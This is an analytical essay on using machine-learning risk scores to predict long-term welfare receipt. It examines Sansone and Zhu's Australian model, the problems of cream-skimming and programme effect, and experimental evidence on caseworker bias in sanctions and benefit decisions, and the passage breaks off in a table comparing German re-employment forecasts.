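# Machine-learning screening for long-term welfare receipt, and its effect on caseworker bias and cream-skimming

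## Screening welfare recipients: risk scores, caseworker bias and cream-skimming

Risk screening in welfare means using a statistical model to estimate, from a person's records, how long they are likely to stay on benefits or out of work. An agency that has this estimate in the first weeks of a claim can offer help early, rather than after years have passed. The United States had a working system in 1996 and Australia in 1998, and *Statistical profiling in public employment services* (Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven, 2019) listed eleven OECD countries with one. Caseworkers, who are employed by the agency or a contractor, assess recipients and decide what help or obligations follow. Supporters also expect the estimate to correct two faults in how caseworkers allocate help, namely bias between clients and a preference for easy cases, known as cream-skimming.

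### Long-term receipt and the word "dependency"

Income support is a regular payment that covers basic living costs for people with little other income, whether they are unemployed, disabled, studying, or caring for a child or a sick relative. Long-term receipt means spending most or all of several years on it, but agencies use different thresholds. Most employment services count a jobseeker as long-term unemployed after six or twelve months. Sansone and Zhu's *Using Machine Learning to Create an Early Warning System for Welfare Recipients* instead uses the share of days on income support over four years.

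New Zealand's welfare ministry estimates how many more years each recipient will spend on a main benefit before turning 65. Harrow and Walton (2025), in *Benefit System Report 2025*, put the average at 14.3 years, up from 10.8 a decade earlier, and at 22.0 for recipients under 25. Part of that gap exists because younger recipients have more years left before 65, but it still explains why agencies want to act early, because lasting work for one young claimant can avoid two decades of payments. Agencies cannot give everyone intensive help, and many claimants would leave benefits without it. Economists call money spent on helping those claimants deadweight, so agencies that want to help early need to forecast who would otherwise stay on benefits.

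Many of the people whom such a forecast picks out are ill, disabled or caring for someone. The figures in AIHW's *Income support payments for the working age population* (2025), from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, are for March 2025. Disability pensioners had by then spent about 17 years on income support on average and recipients of Carer Payment about 11, against 5 for people on JobSeeker, the main unemployment payment. Disability pensioners and carers together make up 39 per cent of working-age recipients. Australia's Department of Social Services (2025) expects the same two groups to be especially likely to need support in future. Even JobSeeker is partly a disability payment. About 40 per cent of its recipients have a disability and can work only part-time, according to the Australian Parliamentary Library's *Working-age income support recipients*, in part because governments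 tightened the rules for the disability pension and people moved to the lower payment instead. (These averages describe everyone on a payment on one particular day. Such a count catches long-stayers more often than people who pass through in three months, so it probably overstates how long a typical new claimant will stay.)

Policy documents often call long-term receipt "welfare dependency". The term can have a narrow technical meaning, though many people take it to mean more. ASPE's *Welfare Indicators and Risk Factors*, a US government report to Congress, counts people as dependent if more than half of their family's income in a year comes from cash aid to families, food assistance or Supplemental Security Income. Arthur's *Welfare dependency*, a history of the idea for Australia's parliament, traces it back to nineteenth-century writing about paupers. It uses a distinction drawn by the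 American scholars Nancy Fraser and Linda Gordon between economic dependency, which is relying on someone else for subsistence, and moral or psychological dependency, which is a supposed weakness of character. Some officials insist that they mean only economic dependency, but critics answer that the word still implies the moral kind because it evokes drug addiction. A risk score measures only economic dependency, and a high score may reflect a spinal injury or a child who needs constant care.

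### Three ways of sorting recipients

Profiling is the sorting of recipients into groups by expected difficulty. Agencies do it by rule, by caseworker judgement or by statistical model.

A rule selects people by fixed criteria such as age, schooling or months out of work. It is cheap to run and anyone can check it, but it may miss the people at risk. Until October 2018, the employment service in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, aimed to reach jobseekers under 25 within four months and older ones within twelve, although a 55-year-old was less likely to find work than a young person with the same education. Desiere and colleagues point out that such criteria reflect political priorities as well as need.

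Germany, Estonia, Switzerland and some other countries rely on caseworkers to screen jobseekers. A German caseworker interviews a new jobseeker for about an hour and then classes the person as easy or hard to integrate into the labour market. The interview can reveal information that isn't in any database, such as trouble at home, but the classification also depends on which caseworker conducts it.

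A statistical model combines many characteristics into a risk score. Scoring takes less staff time than an interview and, unlike a simple age rule, can distinguish between two people of the same age with different work histories. Agencies often mix these methods. In the Netherlands, a score determines who gets an early interview, and a rule guarantees everyone else one after six months.

### How a risk model is built and used

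Most of these models use supervised learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past cases with known outcomes and applies them to new cases. *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services* (Körtner and Bonoli, 2021) describes the general scheme. To score people on the day they claim, an agency takes everyone who claimed in, say, 2020 and collects what it knew about them on the day they claimed: age, education, past jobs, earlier benefit spells and perhaps the local unemployment rate. Some agencies add a questionnaire. The Dutch one has twenty statements about matters such as job-search plans.

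The agency next chooses which outcome to predict. This technical choice is also a policy decision, because it affects who ranks highest. American states predict whether a claimant will use up 26 weeks of unemployment insurance. Ireland predicts whether a person will move into a job within twelve months, and New Zealand predicts the lifetime cost of income support. A model of lifetime cost will tend to rank a disabled 22-year-old above a 61-year-old who will never work again, because the older person has only a few years of payments left.

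In training, the computer estimates how the characteristics relate to the outcome. The most common technique, logistic regression, multiplies each characteristic by a weight, adds up the results to a total z, and converts z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The computer picks the weights that best fit the past cases. Newer machine-learning methods don't assume a fixed weight for each characteristic. A random forest, for example, builds hundreds of decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions, and averages their answers, so a gap in employment can count for more at 55 than at 25. The gain in accuracy may be small. Desiere and colleagues cite British and Flemish tests in which accuracy depended little on the type of model, and they think the quality and type of the data matter more.

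A flexible model can also overfit, which means it fits accidents of its training cases that will never recur. To detect this, the agency keeps back part of the data, the hold-out sample, and checks the model's predictions on people whose data were not used in training. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person who became a long-term case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. New Zealand's models scored between 0.63 and 0.83.

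To use a risk score, an agency must set a cut-off above which it treats people as high-risk. Some people above the cut-off would have found work soon anyway (false positives), and some below it stay on welfare for years (false negatives). Lowering the cut-off catches more of the long-stayers but adds false positives, and no cut-off eliminates both errors. The budget often determines where the cut-off falls. American states have traditionally ranked claimants by risk and referred those at highest risk first until the places ran out.

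Finally, the caseworker sees a flag or a score. In Ireland and the United States, it largely determines when a person gets an appointment or a referral. In Sweden and Denmark, caseworkers may consult or ignore it, and in Austria they may override its recommendation. The model becomes less accurate as the labour market changes. For example, experience in a growing industry lowers a person's risk only until the industry shrinks, so the agency has to retrain the model on newer cases.

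### Bias, inconsistency and the pull of easy cases

Caseworker bias is a systematic difference in how caseworkers treat recipients who have similar needs but differ in group, such as sex or origin. It is distinct from inconsistency between caseworkers. If one caseworker sends half her clients to training and a colleague sends a tenth of his, a client's chance of training depends on which caseworker they are assigned, even if neither caseworker favours any group.

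Cream-skimming is giving help to people who are likely to succeed anyway, because they are easier to work with or bring in more money. Private contractors have an obvious motive to do this when the government pays them for each client who finds a job. Greer, Schulte and Symon (2018), in *Creaming and parking in marketized employment services*, argue that contracting-out changes services most where providers must compete on price. Cream-skimming can also happen without a profit motive. In an example from the sociologist Peter Blau, cited by Körtner and Bonoli, an employment service began to judge its own staff by placement rates, and they shifted their attention to the clients who were easiest to place. Parking is the related practice of enrolling hard-to-help people and then doing little for them.

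Supporters offer risk scores as a remedy for both caseworker bias and cream-skimming. They claim that a score makes treatment more consistent and fair because the same facts always yield the same number. They also claim that it stops staff and contractors from picking the easiest clients, because the agency knows who is at high risk and can direct help to them, pay more for serving them, or check whether they received any help. Sansone and Zhu make both claims for Australia.

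A model applies the same rule to everyone, but people are treated consistently only if caseworkers act on the scores in the same way. The scores can also be consistently unfair, because they are based on the records of similar people. If employers have turned migrants away in the past, a migrant who is about to find a job may still be flagged as high-risk. IZA World of Labor, a research digest on labour policy, warns that profiling can reinforce discrimination as well as prevent it. However, it is easier for an agency to examine what drives a model's scores than to examine the judgement of several hundred caseworkers.

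A list that ranks people by risk identifies the easy cases as well as the hard ones, so its effect on cream-skimming depends on who holds the list and what they gain by using it. Parking, where providers give hard-to-help participants little support, is harder to prevent with a risk score because it happens after enrolment, when the score has already been used.

### Risk and programme effect

The second claim also assumes that the people at highest risk are the right ones to help. Risk is the chance that someone stays on benefits or out of work. Programme effect is a person's chance of work with the programme minus their chance without it. An invented example shows how much the two can differ. An agency has 100 places on a programme and three groups of claimants, each large enough to fill every place.

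| Group | Chance of work without help | Chance of work with help | In work if the group fills all 100 places | Of these, extra because of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (low risk) | 80% | 82% | 82 | 2 |
| B (medium risk) | 50% | 60% | 60 | 10 |
| C (high risk) | 15% | 22% | 22 | 7 |

A manager who counts successes will fill the places from group A and report 82 people in work, 80 of whom would have been in work anyway. If the government pays a fee for each person in work, a contractor who does the same collects 82 fees for 2 extra jobs. Counting successes rewards cream-skimming, because a contractor who took on group B would report fewer people in work despite producing five times as many extra jobs.

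Choosing by risk fills the places from group C and produces 7 extra jobs, well above the 2 from group A but below the 10 from group B. It is only slightly better than drawing names evenly from the three groups, which could be expected to produce about 6 extra jobs. Most of the gain from risk selection here comes from no longer favouring group A.

The agency could instead let the contractor choose clients and use the score to set the fee. To make a place for C as profitable as a place for A, it would have to pay about 3.7 times as much for each C who finds work (82 divided by 22), and more if C clients cost more to serve. This would remove the contractor's reason to prefer A but give it no reason to seek out B.

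These results depend on how much the programme helps each group. If it had raised group C's chances by only one point, choosing by risk would have done worse than cream-skimming. A government may still put group C first because its need is greatest, which Sansone and Zhu consider legitimate. With the numbers in the table, that choice means three fewer jobs per 100 places.

An agency that wants the most extra jobs would rank people by the programme's effect on them rather than by their risk. Records don't show this effect, because each person either got help or did not, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. Past caseworkers also did not assign help at random. This is known as the selective labels problem, in which outcomes without help are observed only for people who did not receive it. The problem distorts ordinary risk scores too. If an earlier programme worked well for single parents,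 the records show single parents leaving benefits quickly, and a model that doesn't account for the programme will rate them low-risk, so they will be less likely to get help. Austaxpolicy, a policy website that carries Sansone and Zhu's summary of their own work, gives the usual remedy, which is to estimate causal effects, for instance through randomised trials.

Few agencies have modelled how services affect individual clients. New Zealand built a model that estimates how much case management changes a person's lifetime benefit and staff costs. Canada had earlier tried to predict which programme would suit each client. According to Körtner and Bonoli, its models often recommended the same programme for most clients, and different versions gave very different advice. Canada abandoned the system.

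## Australia: predicting time on income support from benefit records

The economists Sansone and Zhu built the best-known Australian model, which estimates risk but not the effect of programmes. They used unusually detailed records, with daily data on more than 32 million people who had contact with Centrelink, the national welfare agency, between 2000 and 2019.

### The sample and the outcome

Sansone and Zhu drew a random 1 per cent sample, 50,615 people, from the about five million people aged 15 to 66 who received a Centrelink payment in 2014. Some were not on income support, because Centrelink also pays family benefits to parents who earn too much to qualify for it. The outcome is the share of days each person spent on income support from 2015 to 2018.

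In the sample, 36.7 per cent of people received income support throughout the four years and 32.3 per cent never received it. The other 31 per cent received it for part of that time. Much of the model's task is therefore to separate the two groups whose position did not change. The age pension also counts as income support here, so a 63-year-old who retired onto it in 2015 or 2016 looks like a long-term case.

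Predicting a share of time, rather than a yes or no, lets an agency choose its cut-off later. Officials with little money could help only people predicted to spend 90 per cent of the period on support. If they had evidence that a programme did nothing for permanent recipients, they could instead choose people with a predicted share between 50 and 75 per cent.

The roughly 1,800 predictors all describe 2014. Claimants fill in a form of 14 to 34 pages and then report their income and living arrangements every fortnight, so Centrelink has detailed records of their benefits, jobs, working hours, children, relationships, rent and changes of address. But education is missing for 53 per cent of the sample, and nothing measures motivation directly, so Sansone and Zhu approximate it with more than 60 measures of how long and how steadily people had worked or claimed benefits. The strongest predictors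 need months of benefit history, which a new claimant may not have, so the results don't confirm their suggestion that such a model could score people as soon as they register.

### How the algorithms work

Sansone and Zhu trained their models on 80 per cent of the sample and kept the other 20 per cent, 10,123 people, as the hold-out sample. Ordinary regression gives each predictor one weight, chosen to minimise the squared errors. With 1,800 predictors, plus combinations of them, it would overfit badly, so Sansone and Zhu used three algorithms that limit overfitting in different ways.

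LASSO is ordinary regression with a charge on the weights. It picks the weights b that minimise

Σ(actual − predicted)² + λ Σ|b|

where λ (lambda) sets the size of the charge. At λ = 0 this is ordinary regression. As λ rises, the weights shrink, and those of weak predictors fall to exactly zero, so these predictors drop out. To choose λ, the researchers divided the training data into five parts, fitted the model on four, tested it on the fifth, rotated the parts and kept the value with the smallest average error. LASSO ended up with 323 predictors.

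Support vector regression penalises only errors larger than a set margin. It compares each person with similar training cases, so it can fit curved relationships that a single weight per predictor would miss. This comparison also makes it hard to tell which predictors drive a given score.

Boosting builds small decision trees one after another, each fitted to reduce the errors of the earlier trees. Sansone and Zhu used 72 predictors and let each tree combine up to six of them. A short job, for example, could then matter differently for a young parent in public housing than for an older man who owns his home.

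They regressed the actual outcome on the three sets of predictions and used the resulting weights to average them. This helped only a little because the predictions were already nearly the same, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99.

### What "22% more accurate" means

The main measure of accuracy is R-squared, the squared correlation between predicted and actual time on income support. It ranges from 0 per cent, when predictions and outcomes are uncorrelated, to 100 per cent, when they are perfectly correlated. Some results on the hold-out sample follow.

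| Predictors, all from 2014 | Method | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of the government's three target groups | Ordinary regression | 6.5% |
| Age | Ordinary regression | 17.4% |
| Sex, age, education, family, migration status and similar | Ordinary regression | 30.6% |
| Types of income support received | Ordinary regression | 59.5% |
| Types of income support received, personal characteristics and location | Ordinary regression | 62.5% |
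| Ten predictors that boosting ranked highest | Ordinary regression | 72.5% |
| All 1,800 or so | LASSO | 74.7% |
| All 1,800 or so | Support vector regression | 75.4% |
| All 1,800 or so | Boosting | 75.5% |
| All 1,800 or so | Weighted combination | 76.3% |

The combined model beats the regression's 62.5 per cent by 13.8 percentage points, a relative gain of 22 per cent. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls from about 13 months to about 10½ months out of 48. This is a real improvement, but predictions for any one person can still be far off.

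Sansone and Zhu built the regression that scored 62.5 per cent as a benchmark. It was not a system in use, although the University of Exeter's press release, *Algorithms 22% more accurate at predicting welfare dependency*, compares the algorithms with "standard early warning systems". The only official targeting they tested was the government's choice of three groups, which scored 6.5 per cent. The algorithms' gain over that targeting is far larger than 22 per cent.

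However, those groups are a weak benchmark. They come from the Try, Test and Learn Fund, which paid for trials of new ways to keep people from staying on welfare for years. The 2016–17 federal budget gave the fund A$96.1 million over four years (Baxter, Povey and colleagues, 2021, *Try, Test and Learn Evaluation*). It began with carers aged 24 or under, parents aged 18 or under, and students. Officials chose these groups partly from an actuarial valuation of lifetime welfare costs and partly because existing services were inadequate or the groups seemed likely to respond to help. A 17-year-old parent may have a high lifetime welfare cost and still spend less of the next four years on income support than a 55-year-old disability pensioner, so the groups can predict four-year receipt poorly without having been the wrong choice for the fund.

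The benchmark is also coarser than the policy. The Department of Social Services' *About the Fund* describes the student group as students at risk of long-term unemployment and unemployed former students, while Sansone and Zhu's indicator covers everyone on a particular student payment. They did not test the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, the scoring tool that sorts people entering Australian employment services, which would have been the more natural comparison.

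### The A$0.99 billion

Sansone and Zhu also compare the three target groups with about the same number of people whom their model ranks as highest-risk. They estimate that the people ranked by the model received A$0.99 billion a year more in welfare payments, roughly a tenth of annual spending on unemployment benefits. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not show the working.

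The A$0.99 billion is the difference between what two groups of people cost, not a saving, although the press release describes a method that could save governments billions and Sansone and Zhu write of "substantial savings". Many of the people a model identifies as likely to be on income support throughout will be disability pensioners, who could receive up to A$20,700 in 2018, compared with A$12,400 on unemployment benefits. Identifying them saves nothing unless someone then helps them leave income support (or cuts their payments, which nobody in this debate proposes).

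If a programme reduced payments by 2 per cent in either group, choosing the model's group would save about A$20 million a year more than choosing the government's, before the cost of the programme. Choosing the model's group might well save less if the programme did not reduce payments to disability pensioners, who do not face the job-search requirements that unemployed people do.

### Where the accuracy comes from

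Ten predictors in an ordinary regression reach 72.5 per cent. So 10 of the 13.8 points come from using better predictors, and the more flexible methods and the remaining predictors add 3.8. Boosting did have to find those ten among 1,800, which is a good reason to use machine learning when designing a score. Once it has found them, an agency could run the score in a spreadsheet, and Sansone and Zhu recommend this route where technical or political obstacles rule out anything more complicated. (The ten predictors that LASSO ranked highest did less well, at 64.1 per cent.)

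Three of the ten predictors on the list account for 85 per cent of the total influence in the boosting model. The most influential is the number of days on income support in 2014, at 69.5 per cent. The second is a marker for missing job data, at 11.6 per cent, which coincides exactly with whether someone was on income support in 2014. The third is receipt of a payment in the last quarter of that year, at 4.3 per cent. Put crudely, the model predicts that people who spent 2014 on income support will spend the next four years on it.

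The 62.5 per cent regression could not use this fact fully because it had only yes-or-no markers for each type of payment. A person on benefits for two weeks of 2014 looked the same as one on them for 52. Adding the number of days would probably have closed much of the gap, but Sansone and Zhu do not report a regression with only that change. In Austaxpolicy, they highlight subtler patterns that machine learning detected, such as unstable income and frequent moves, but income fluctuation has an influence of 1.5 out of 100 in boosting, and residential moves are not in its top ten predictors.

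### Harder tests

To check whether the model does well only because so many people are permanently on support, Sansone and Zhu removed everyone who had been on it throughout 2011–14. LASSO's R-squared fell to 66.8 per cent and the comparable regression's fell to 53.6 per cent, so LASSO kept almost all of its advantage. A LASSO model trained on other states and tested on people in Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory reached 73.4 per cent, close to its national result.

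Machine learning did less well at predicting a later period. Sansone and Zhu trained LASSO on the share of 2015–16 that people spent on income support, then used it to predict the share for 2017–18. It reached 58.6 per cent, against 52.2 for a regression with personal characteristics and benefit history. That gain of 6.4 points is less than half of the headline figure. Even this test was easier than real use, because the same 50,615 people appear in both periods, while an agency would train its model on one set of claimants and apply it to later ones. With a four-year outcome, a model built on people from 2014 would have been ready in 2019, just before the pandemic changed the labour market. Sansone and Zhu acknowledge that their data come from stable or improving years.

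A yes-or-no version of the model predicts who will be on income support for all four years. It was right for 88.8 per cent of people and identified 86.7 per cent of the permanent recipients. The best simple model was right for 78.1 per cent of people and identified 74.2 per cent of the permanent recipients. If the hold-out sample has the same share of permanent recipients as the full sample, these rates imply the following for every 1,000 people.

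| Model | Permanent recipients found | Permanent recipients missed | Others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple model | 272 | 95 | 124 |
| LASSO | 318 | 49 | 63 |

Halving the number of people wrongly flagged may matter more to an agency than a 22 per cent increase in R-squared, because each of them can take up a place on a programme. But "wrongly flagged" is defined strictly here and includes people who left income support for only a few weeks.

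For unemployment benefits alone, machine learning adds about 3 points, with LASSO reaching 86.2 per cent and the best regression 83.1. Both numbers look suspiciously high. Sansone and Zhu report that 30.3 per cent of their sample were on unemployment benefits throughout 2015–18 and 36.7 per cent were on some form of income support throughout, which would mean that about five in six permanent recipients were on unemployment benefits. Yet by their count, about 61 per cent of the people on support throughout 2011–14 were receiving a disability pension or a carer's payment. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the result for unemployment benefits deserves less trust than the others.

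### Sanctions as predictors

Some predictors record sanctions, in which Centrelink suspends or ends a payment because someone failed to meet a requirement such as looking for work. The number of sanctions is among the ten most important predictors in LASSO, and a termination for failing the activity test ranks fourth in boosting. Sansone and Zhu suggest that a sanction may reflect the recipient's disorganisation or delay, though they accept that it may also reflect other constraints.

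A cancelled payment may also reflect an official's mistake. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that 964 jobseekers' payments had been unlawfully cancelled between April 2022 and July 2024, as The Point reported in *Employment services system faces major reform after years of criticism and failure* (2026). These cases came after the period covered by Sansone and Zhu's data, but a model trained on newer records would use each wrongful cancellation as if it were accurate information about the recipient. The cancellations could also distort the outcome the model is trained to predict, because a person who loses a payment counts as having left income support, just like a person who finds a job.

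The LASSO model predicts less time on support for people with more sanctions, other things equal. This is only one of 323 weights, so it should be interpreted cautiously. But if caseworkers or contractors report one group more readily than another for the same conduct, members of that group could get lower risk scores and so less help.

### The argument about bias

Sansone and Zhu say a model could make treatment more consistent and also detect caseworkers' conscious and unconscious bias. For instance, an agency could compare how often caseworkers referred men and women with the same risk score to training. If the rates differed widely, managers could ask caseworkers about the difference.

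They also address the objection that the model itself may discriminate. They argue that deleting race or migration status from the inputs may not help, because an algorithm can find other variables that carry much the same information. They point to research in which keeping such characteristics, but using the predictions differently for different groups, improved both equity and efficiency. For example, an agency could set a lower cut-off for a group it wanted to prioritise. On this view, a model that rates Indigenous people as high-risk could benefit them, as long as caseworkers then "target and properly support them".

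Unemployed Australians must meet activity requirements or risk losing their payments, so a high score could lead to closer supervision as easily as to better help. Indigenous status alone explains only 1.3 per cent of the variation in time on support, so a model can be accurate without relying much on it. But Sansone and Zhu do not report error rates by group, so readers cannot tell whether their model wrongly flags or overlooks Indigenous people, women or migrants more often than others.

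The larger gap is that no caseworker took part in the study, which compares models only with each other. Caseworkers can already see these records, and they also meet the people concerned. They might predict better than the regression, which had an R-squared of 62.5 per cent, or much worse. R-squared also does not measure how evenly caseworkers treat people. Sansone and Zhu's claim about bias is a reasonable hypothesis, but they had no data to test it.

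### The argument about cream-skimming

Australia contracts out all its employment services for unemployed people and pays providers partly by results. Sansone and Zhu argue that the government could use risk scores to set providers' fees and to audit whether high-risk clients received their share of attention. Automatic screening would also give caseworkers, who have more than 100 clients each on average, some more time to spend with them.

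The audit is the more original idea, and it seems sound in principle. A contractor will find it harder to claim that a neglected client needed no help when Centrelink's own records put that client in the top tenth for risk. To run the audit, the government would need to know the hours of contact or the money spent on each client. Sansone and Zhu have no such data, so they could not try it.

The audit also does not depend much on machine learning. Contractors serve people on unemployment benefits, not disability pensioners or carers, and for this group LASSO improved on an ordinary regression by about 3 points. If those results can be trusted at all, a government wanting to audit its contractors could have started with the ordinary regression.

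Baxter and colleagues found that half of the projects in Try, Test and Learn recruited people who were, on average, less disadvantaged than the typical eligible recipient. Half of all clients were outside the target age, not on income support when they started, or both. This may not have been deliberate, since people with fewer problems may be easier to reach and quicker to volunteer. The programme was designed around forecasts of long-term cost, but these selected groups, and the projects still had to find individuals within them. A personal risk score would at least have made the drift towards less disadvantaged clients visible early on.

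The fund's results also show that identifying people does not ensure that projects help them. Baxter and colleagues used six months of data to compare 3,379 clients of 34 projects with similar non-participants, and found limited evidence of a short-term effect. They expect benefits later, but these data cannot confirm that.

### Sorting the people at risk

Sansone and Zhu treat a list of high-risk people as only a starting point, and in *Austaxpolicy* they sketch how caseworkers might use it: online resources or occasional check-ins for people with low scores, job training or counselling for those with moderate scores, and intensive case management, mental health care or housing assistance for those with high scores. They want scores to complement caseworkers, and they cite Robodebt, the government's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, as a reason for caution and independent auditing.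 The three levels of help still depend on the assumption that people at higher risk have a greater need for intensive help. Sansone and Zhu also call for randomised trials among the people identified by the scores, which would test this assumption.

They also tried to divide the at-risk people into types. They used hierarchical clustering, which starts with each person as a separate group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until only one remains. They then used statistical indices to choose the number of clusters, arrived at five, and left out one that contained only five people.

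| People in the cluster | What stands out |
|---|---|
| 258 | Many disability pensioners and carers |
| 3,108 | More immigrants (31%); a third aged 55 to 64 |
| 1,126 | Younger and more often Indigenous (16%); many on unemployment benefits |
| 1,009 | Mostly women (70%); many on parenting payments (42%) |

Sansone and Zhu warn that putting such different people into the same programme could do harm. That is plausible, but the clusters are a rough guide to what people need. More than half of the people fall into one cluster, and of two 58-year-old immigrants in it, one might need language classes and the other treatment for a bad back. The method groups people by how similar their records are, without any information on which programmes helped them.

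### Australian employment services in 2026

In 2026 the federal government was planning to replace its existing score, the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, according to HRD's *Australia's broken jobs system gets its biggest shake-up in decades*. The May budget set aside A$27.5 million over four years to develop and trial a new assessment. *New assessment and triaging*, a fact sheet from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, describes the current process as "a blunt tool" that relies too heavily on numerical scoring. The government is extending its current contracts with providers by 16 months, according to the department's *Questions and Answers*, so the old arrangements will not end immediately.

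The plans for the new assessment emphasise more capable assessors, reassessment when circumstances change, and an entry process in which people feel comfortable disclosing their problems. They do not mention machine learning, but they leave open how assessors will turn the information into a decision, so a statistical score could return in some form.

Sansone and Zhu's model would address only part of the department's complaint. It uses records that Centrelink already holds, so it needs no new questionnaire. But its score would not account for a violent partner or an untreated illness that a claimant had never told Centrelink about. The department also wants to change what it pays providers for. Twenty-eight years after Australia began to score its jobseekers, *Shaping the future of employment services*, the department's discussion paper on the reforms, concludes that the current incentives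 lead providers to spend disproportionate effort on the people most likely to get a job.

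## How accurate and how fair caseworkers' own judgements are

Sansone and Zhu compared models only with other models, so their results cannot show whether a risk score would improve on caseworkers' own judgement. That depends on how well caseworkers already predict who will stay out of work, and on how evenly they treat clients. Researchers have mostly studied these questions separately. They measure accuracy by recording caseworkers' forecasts about real clients and later checking who found a job, and they test for bias by giving caseworkers invented clients and varying the name.

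### Sanctions in Florida

A gap in sanction rates between racial groups does not prove bias, because the groups may differ in how often they miss appointments. In *Deciding to discipline* (2009), Schram, Soss and colleagues avoided this problem by giving Florida welfare caseworkers invented cases, with the client's name varied at random, and asking whether they would sanction the client. A sanction in Florida immediately stopped cash aid for the whole family.

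In one case, a 28-year-old single mother misses a week of compulsory community work because she no longer trusts her childminder, and goes back after the agency writes to her. Caseworkers read that her name was either Emily O'Brien or Sonya Perez, and that she had either one child, or four children and another on the way. In the other case, a 26-year-old mother skips an interview with a house-cleaning firm because she has heard that a better job may come up. She was called either Emily O'Brien or Lakisha Williams, and some versions added that the agency had sanctioned her two months earlier. The researchers treated the large family and the earlier sanction as discrediting markers, meaning details that fit stereotypes about welfare recipients.

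Houser (2008), in *Deciding to Discipline*, a conference talk on the same experiment, gave the estimated probability that a caseworker would impose a sanction.

| Case | White name, no marker | White name, marker | Minority name, no marker | Minority name, marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed community work (Hispanic name) | 14% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Skipped interview (Black name) | 67% | 75% | 66% | 97% |

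Schram and colleagues conclude that the markers made caseworkers more likely to recommend sanctions for Latina and Black clients but not for white ones. The results for the skipped interview fit that conclusion well, but those for the missed community work fit it less well, because the marker added 7 or 8 points regardless of the client's name, and most of the gap came from the name itself. The percentages are also rough, since each analysis had about 95 caseworkers split across four versions of the case, or about 24 per version.

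Caseworkers with more than two years' experience were less likely to impose a sanction in either case. White caseworkers were no more likely than their colleagues to sanction minority clients, which suggests that a more diverse staff would not have removed the bias. The Society Pages, a sociology website, draws that conclusion in its summary of the Florida research and adds that race-neutral rules are not enough either.

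The researchers also checked records of real sanctions. Among 6,214 new clients, Houser reported, Hispanic women were no more likely than white women to be sanctioned, however many children they had. Among people who had left welfare and returned, Black clients with an earlier sanction were sanctioned at a rate 29 per cent higher than white clients without one. For white clients with an earlier sanction, the increase was 3 per cent and not statistically significant. These records cannot rule out differences in conduct, but they support the experiment's finding for Black clients and not the one for Hispanic clients. Fording, Soss and Schram (2011) also analysed administrative data in *Race and the Local Politics of Punishment*, and found that the effect of race depended heavily on the client's other characteristics, on local politics and on how much control the state gave to local officials.

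Results from Europe also vary. *Protected against all odds?* (Gschwind, Ratzmann and Beste, 2021) reports that a Danish version of the experiment found a similar bias against clients with Middle Eastern names, but a Norwegian version did not. The paper's own study linked a survey to the benefit records of roughly 20,000 people in Germany and found that immigrants tended to receive fewer sanctions than other recipients, especially if they had recently arrived as refugees. Interviews with job-centre staff suggested that this was because caseworkers were lenient with people who seemed to have little control over their chances of work. This leniency could be seen as a bias in favour of immigrants or as a sensible response to clients who do not yet speak German.

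### Enquiries and benefit claims in Germany

Hemker and Rink (2017), in *Multiple Dimensions of Bureaucratic Discrimination*, studied how German welfare offices treat people who have not yet claimed benefits. According to the news site The Local, they sent 408 emails in 2014 and 2015 asking which documents an applicant needed for the basic unemployment benefit. The invented senders had German, Turkish or Romanian names and also varied in sex, occupation and writing style.

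Response rates did not differ measurably between names, but people with foreign names more often got incomplete or less detailed information, which could discourage them from applying. The difference seemed larger in offices run by local governments than in those run by the national agency. That comparison is weaker evidence than the one between names, because offices were not randomly assigned to local or national control.

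Hemker and Rink would have found no discrimination if they had counted only replies. Sansone and Zhu's proposed check, which compares referral rates for clients with the same risk score, could miss discrimination in the same way. Two clients with the same score might both get an appointment, but only one might get useful advice there.

In the most recent large experiment, *Illiberal Norms, Media Reporting, and Bureaucratic Discrimination*, Ruess, Schneider and Vogler (2025) asked 1,400 German caseworkers to make decisions about pairs of invented claimants for unemployment benefit. The caseworkers came from 60 job centres, according to Zeppelin University's *New Publication in Comparative Political Studies* (2025). They discriminated more against Romanian applicants in regions with more anti-immigrant sentiment, particularly if they had just seen negative news about immigrants. A claimant's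 treatment may therefore depend on where they live and on that week's news, and a fixed scoring rule would at least remove that source of variation. However, Raaphorst, Ashikali and Groeneveld tested 3,109 Dutch front-line officials from a range of services and reported mixed findings.

These experiments measured bias in sanctions, in answers to enquiries and in decisions on benefit claims. None measured who gets a training place or intensive counselling, which is the decision a risk score is supposed to guide. It is still reasonable to suspect that caseworkers who discriminate over sanctions also discriminate over help. A German report of December 2025, summarised by tuenews (2026), is more relevant to decisions about help. It raises the possibility that resentment of Ukrainians leads job centres to push them into low-wage work too early, but it relies on 82 interviews in 22 job centres,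 so it cannot show how common this is.

### A caseworker, a jobseeker and an algorithm predict the same outcome

*Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) compared three forecasts for the same 1,158 newly unemployed people in Germany, all of whom were over 25 and received unemployment insurance.

The caseworkers' forecasts came from the agency's files. German caseworkers had to place each new client in one of six categories, two of which meant they expected the person to find a job within six months. The jobseekers gave their own estimate, as a percentage, to a survey company about a month after becoming unemployed. The third forecast came from a random forest that the researchers trained on 29,130 people who had become unemployed in the same five regions a year earlier. The model used age, sex, education, the last job, and seven years of earnings and benefit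 history.

Some 53.2 per cent of the jobseekers found work within six months of the survey, so someone who predicted success for everyone would have been right that often. The algorithm was right for 64.7 per cent of people, the jobseekers for 63.0 per cent and the caseworkers for 59.7 per cent. None of the three was very accurate, and van den Berg and colleagues report that the differences between them were not statistically significant.

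The forecasters also made different kinds of mistakes. Here, "flagged" means predicted not to find a job within six months. For every 1,000 people, of whom 468 did not find work in that time, the published results imply roughly the following.

| Forecast by | Flagged, and found no job | Not flagged, but found no job | Flagged, but found a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 221 | 247 | 107 |
| Jobseeker | 151 | 317 | 53 |
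| Caseworker | 267 | 201 | 202 |

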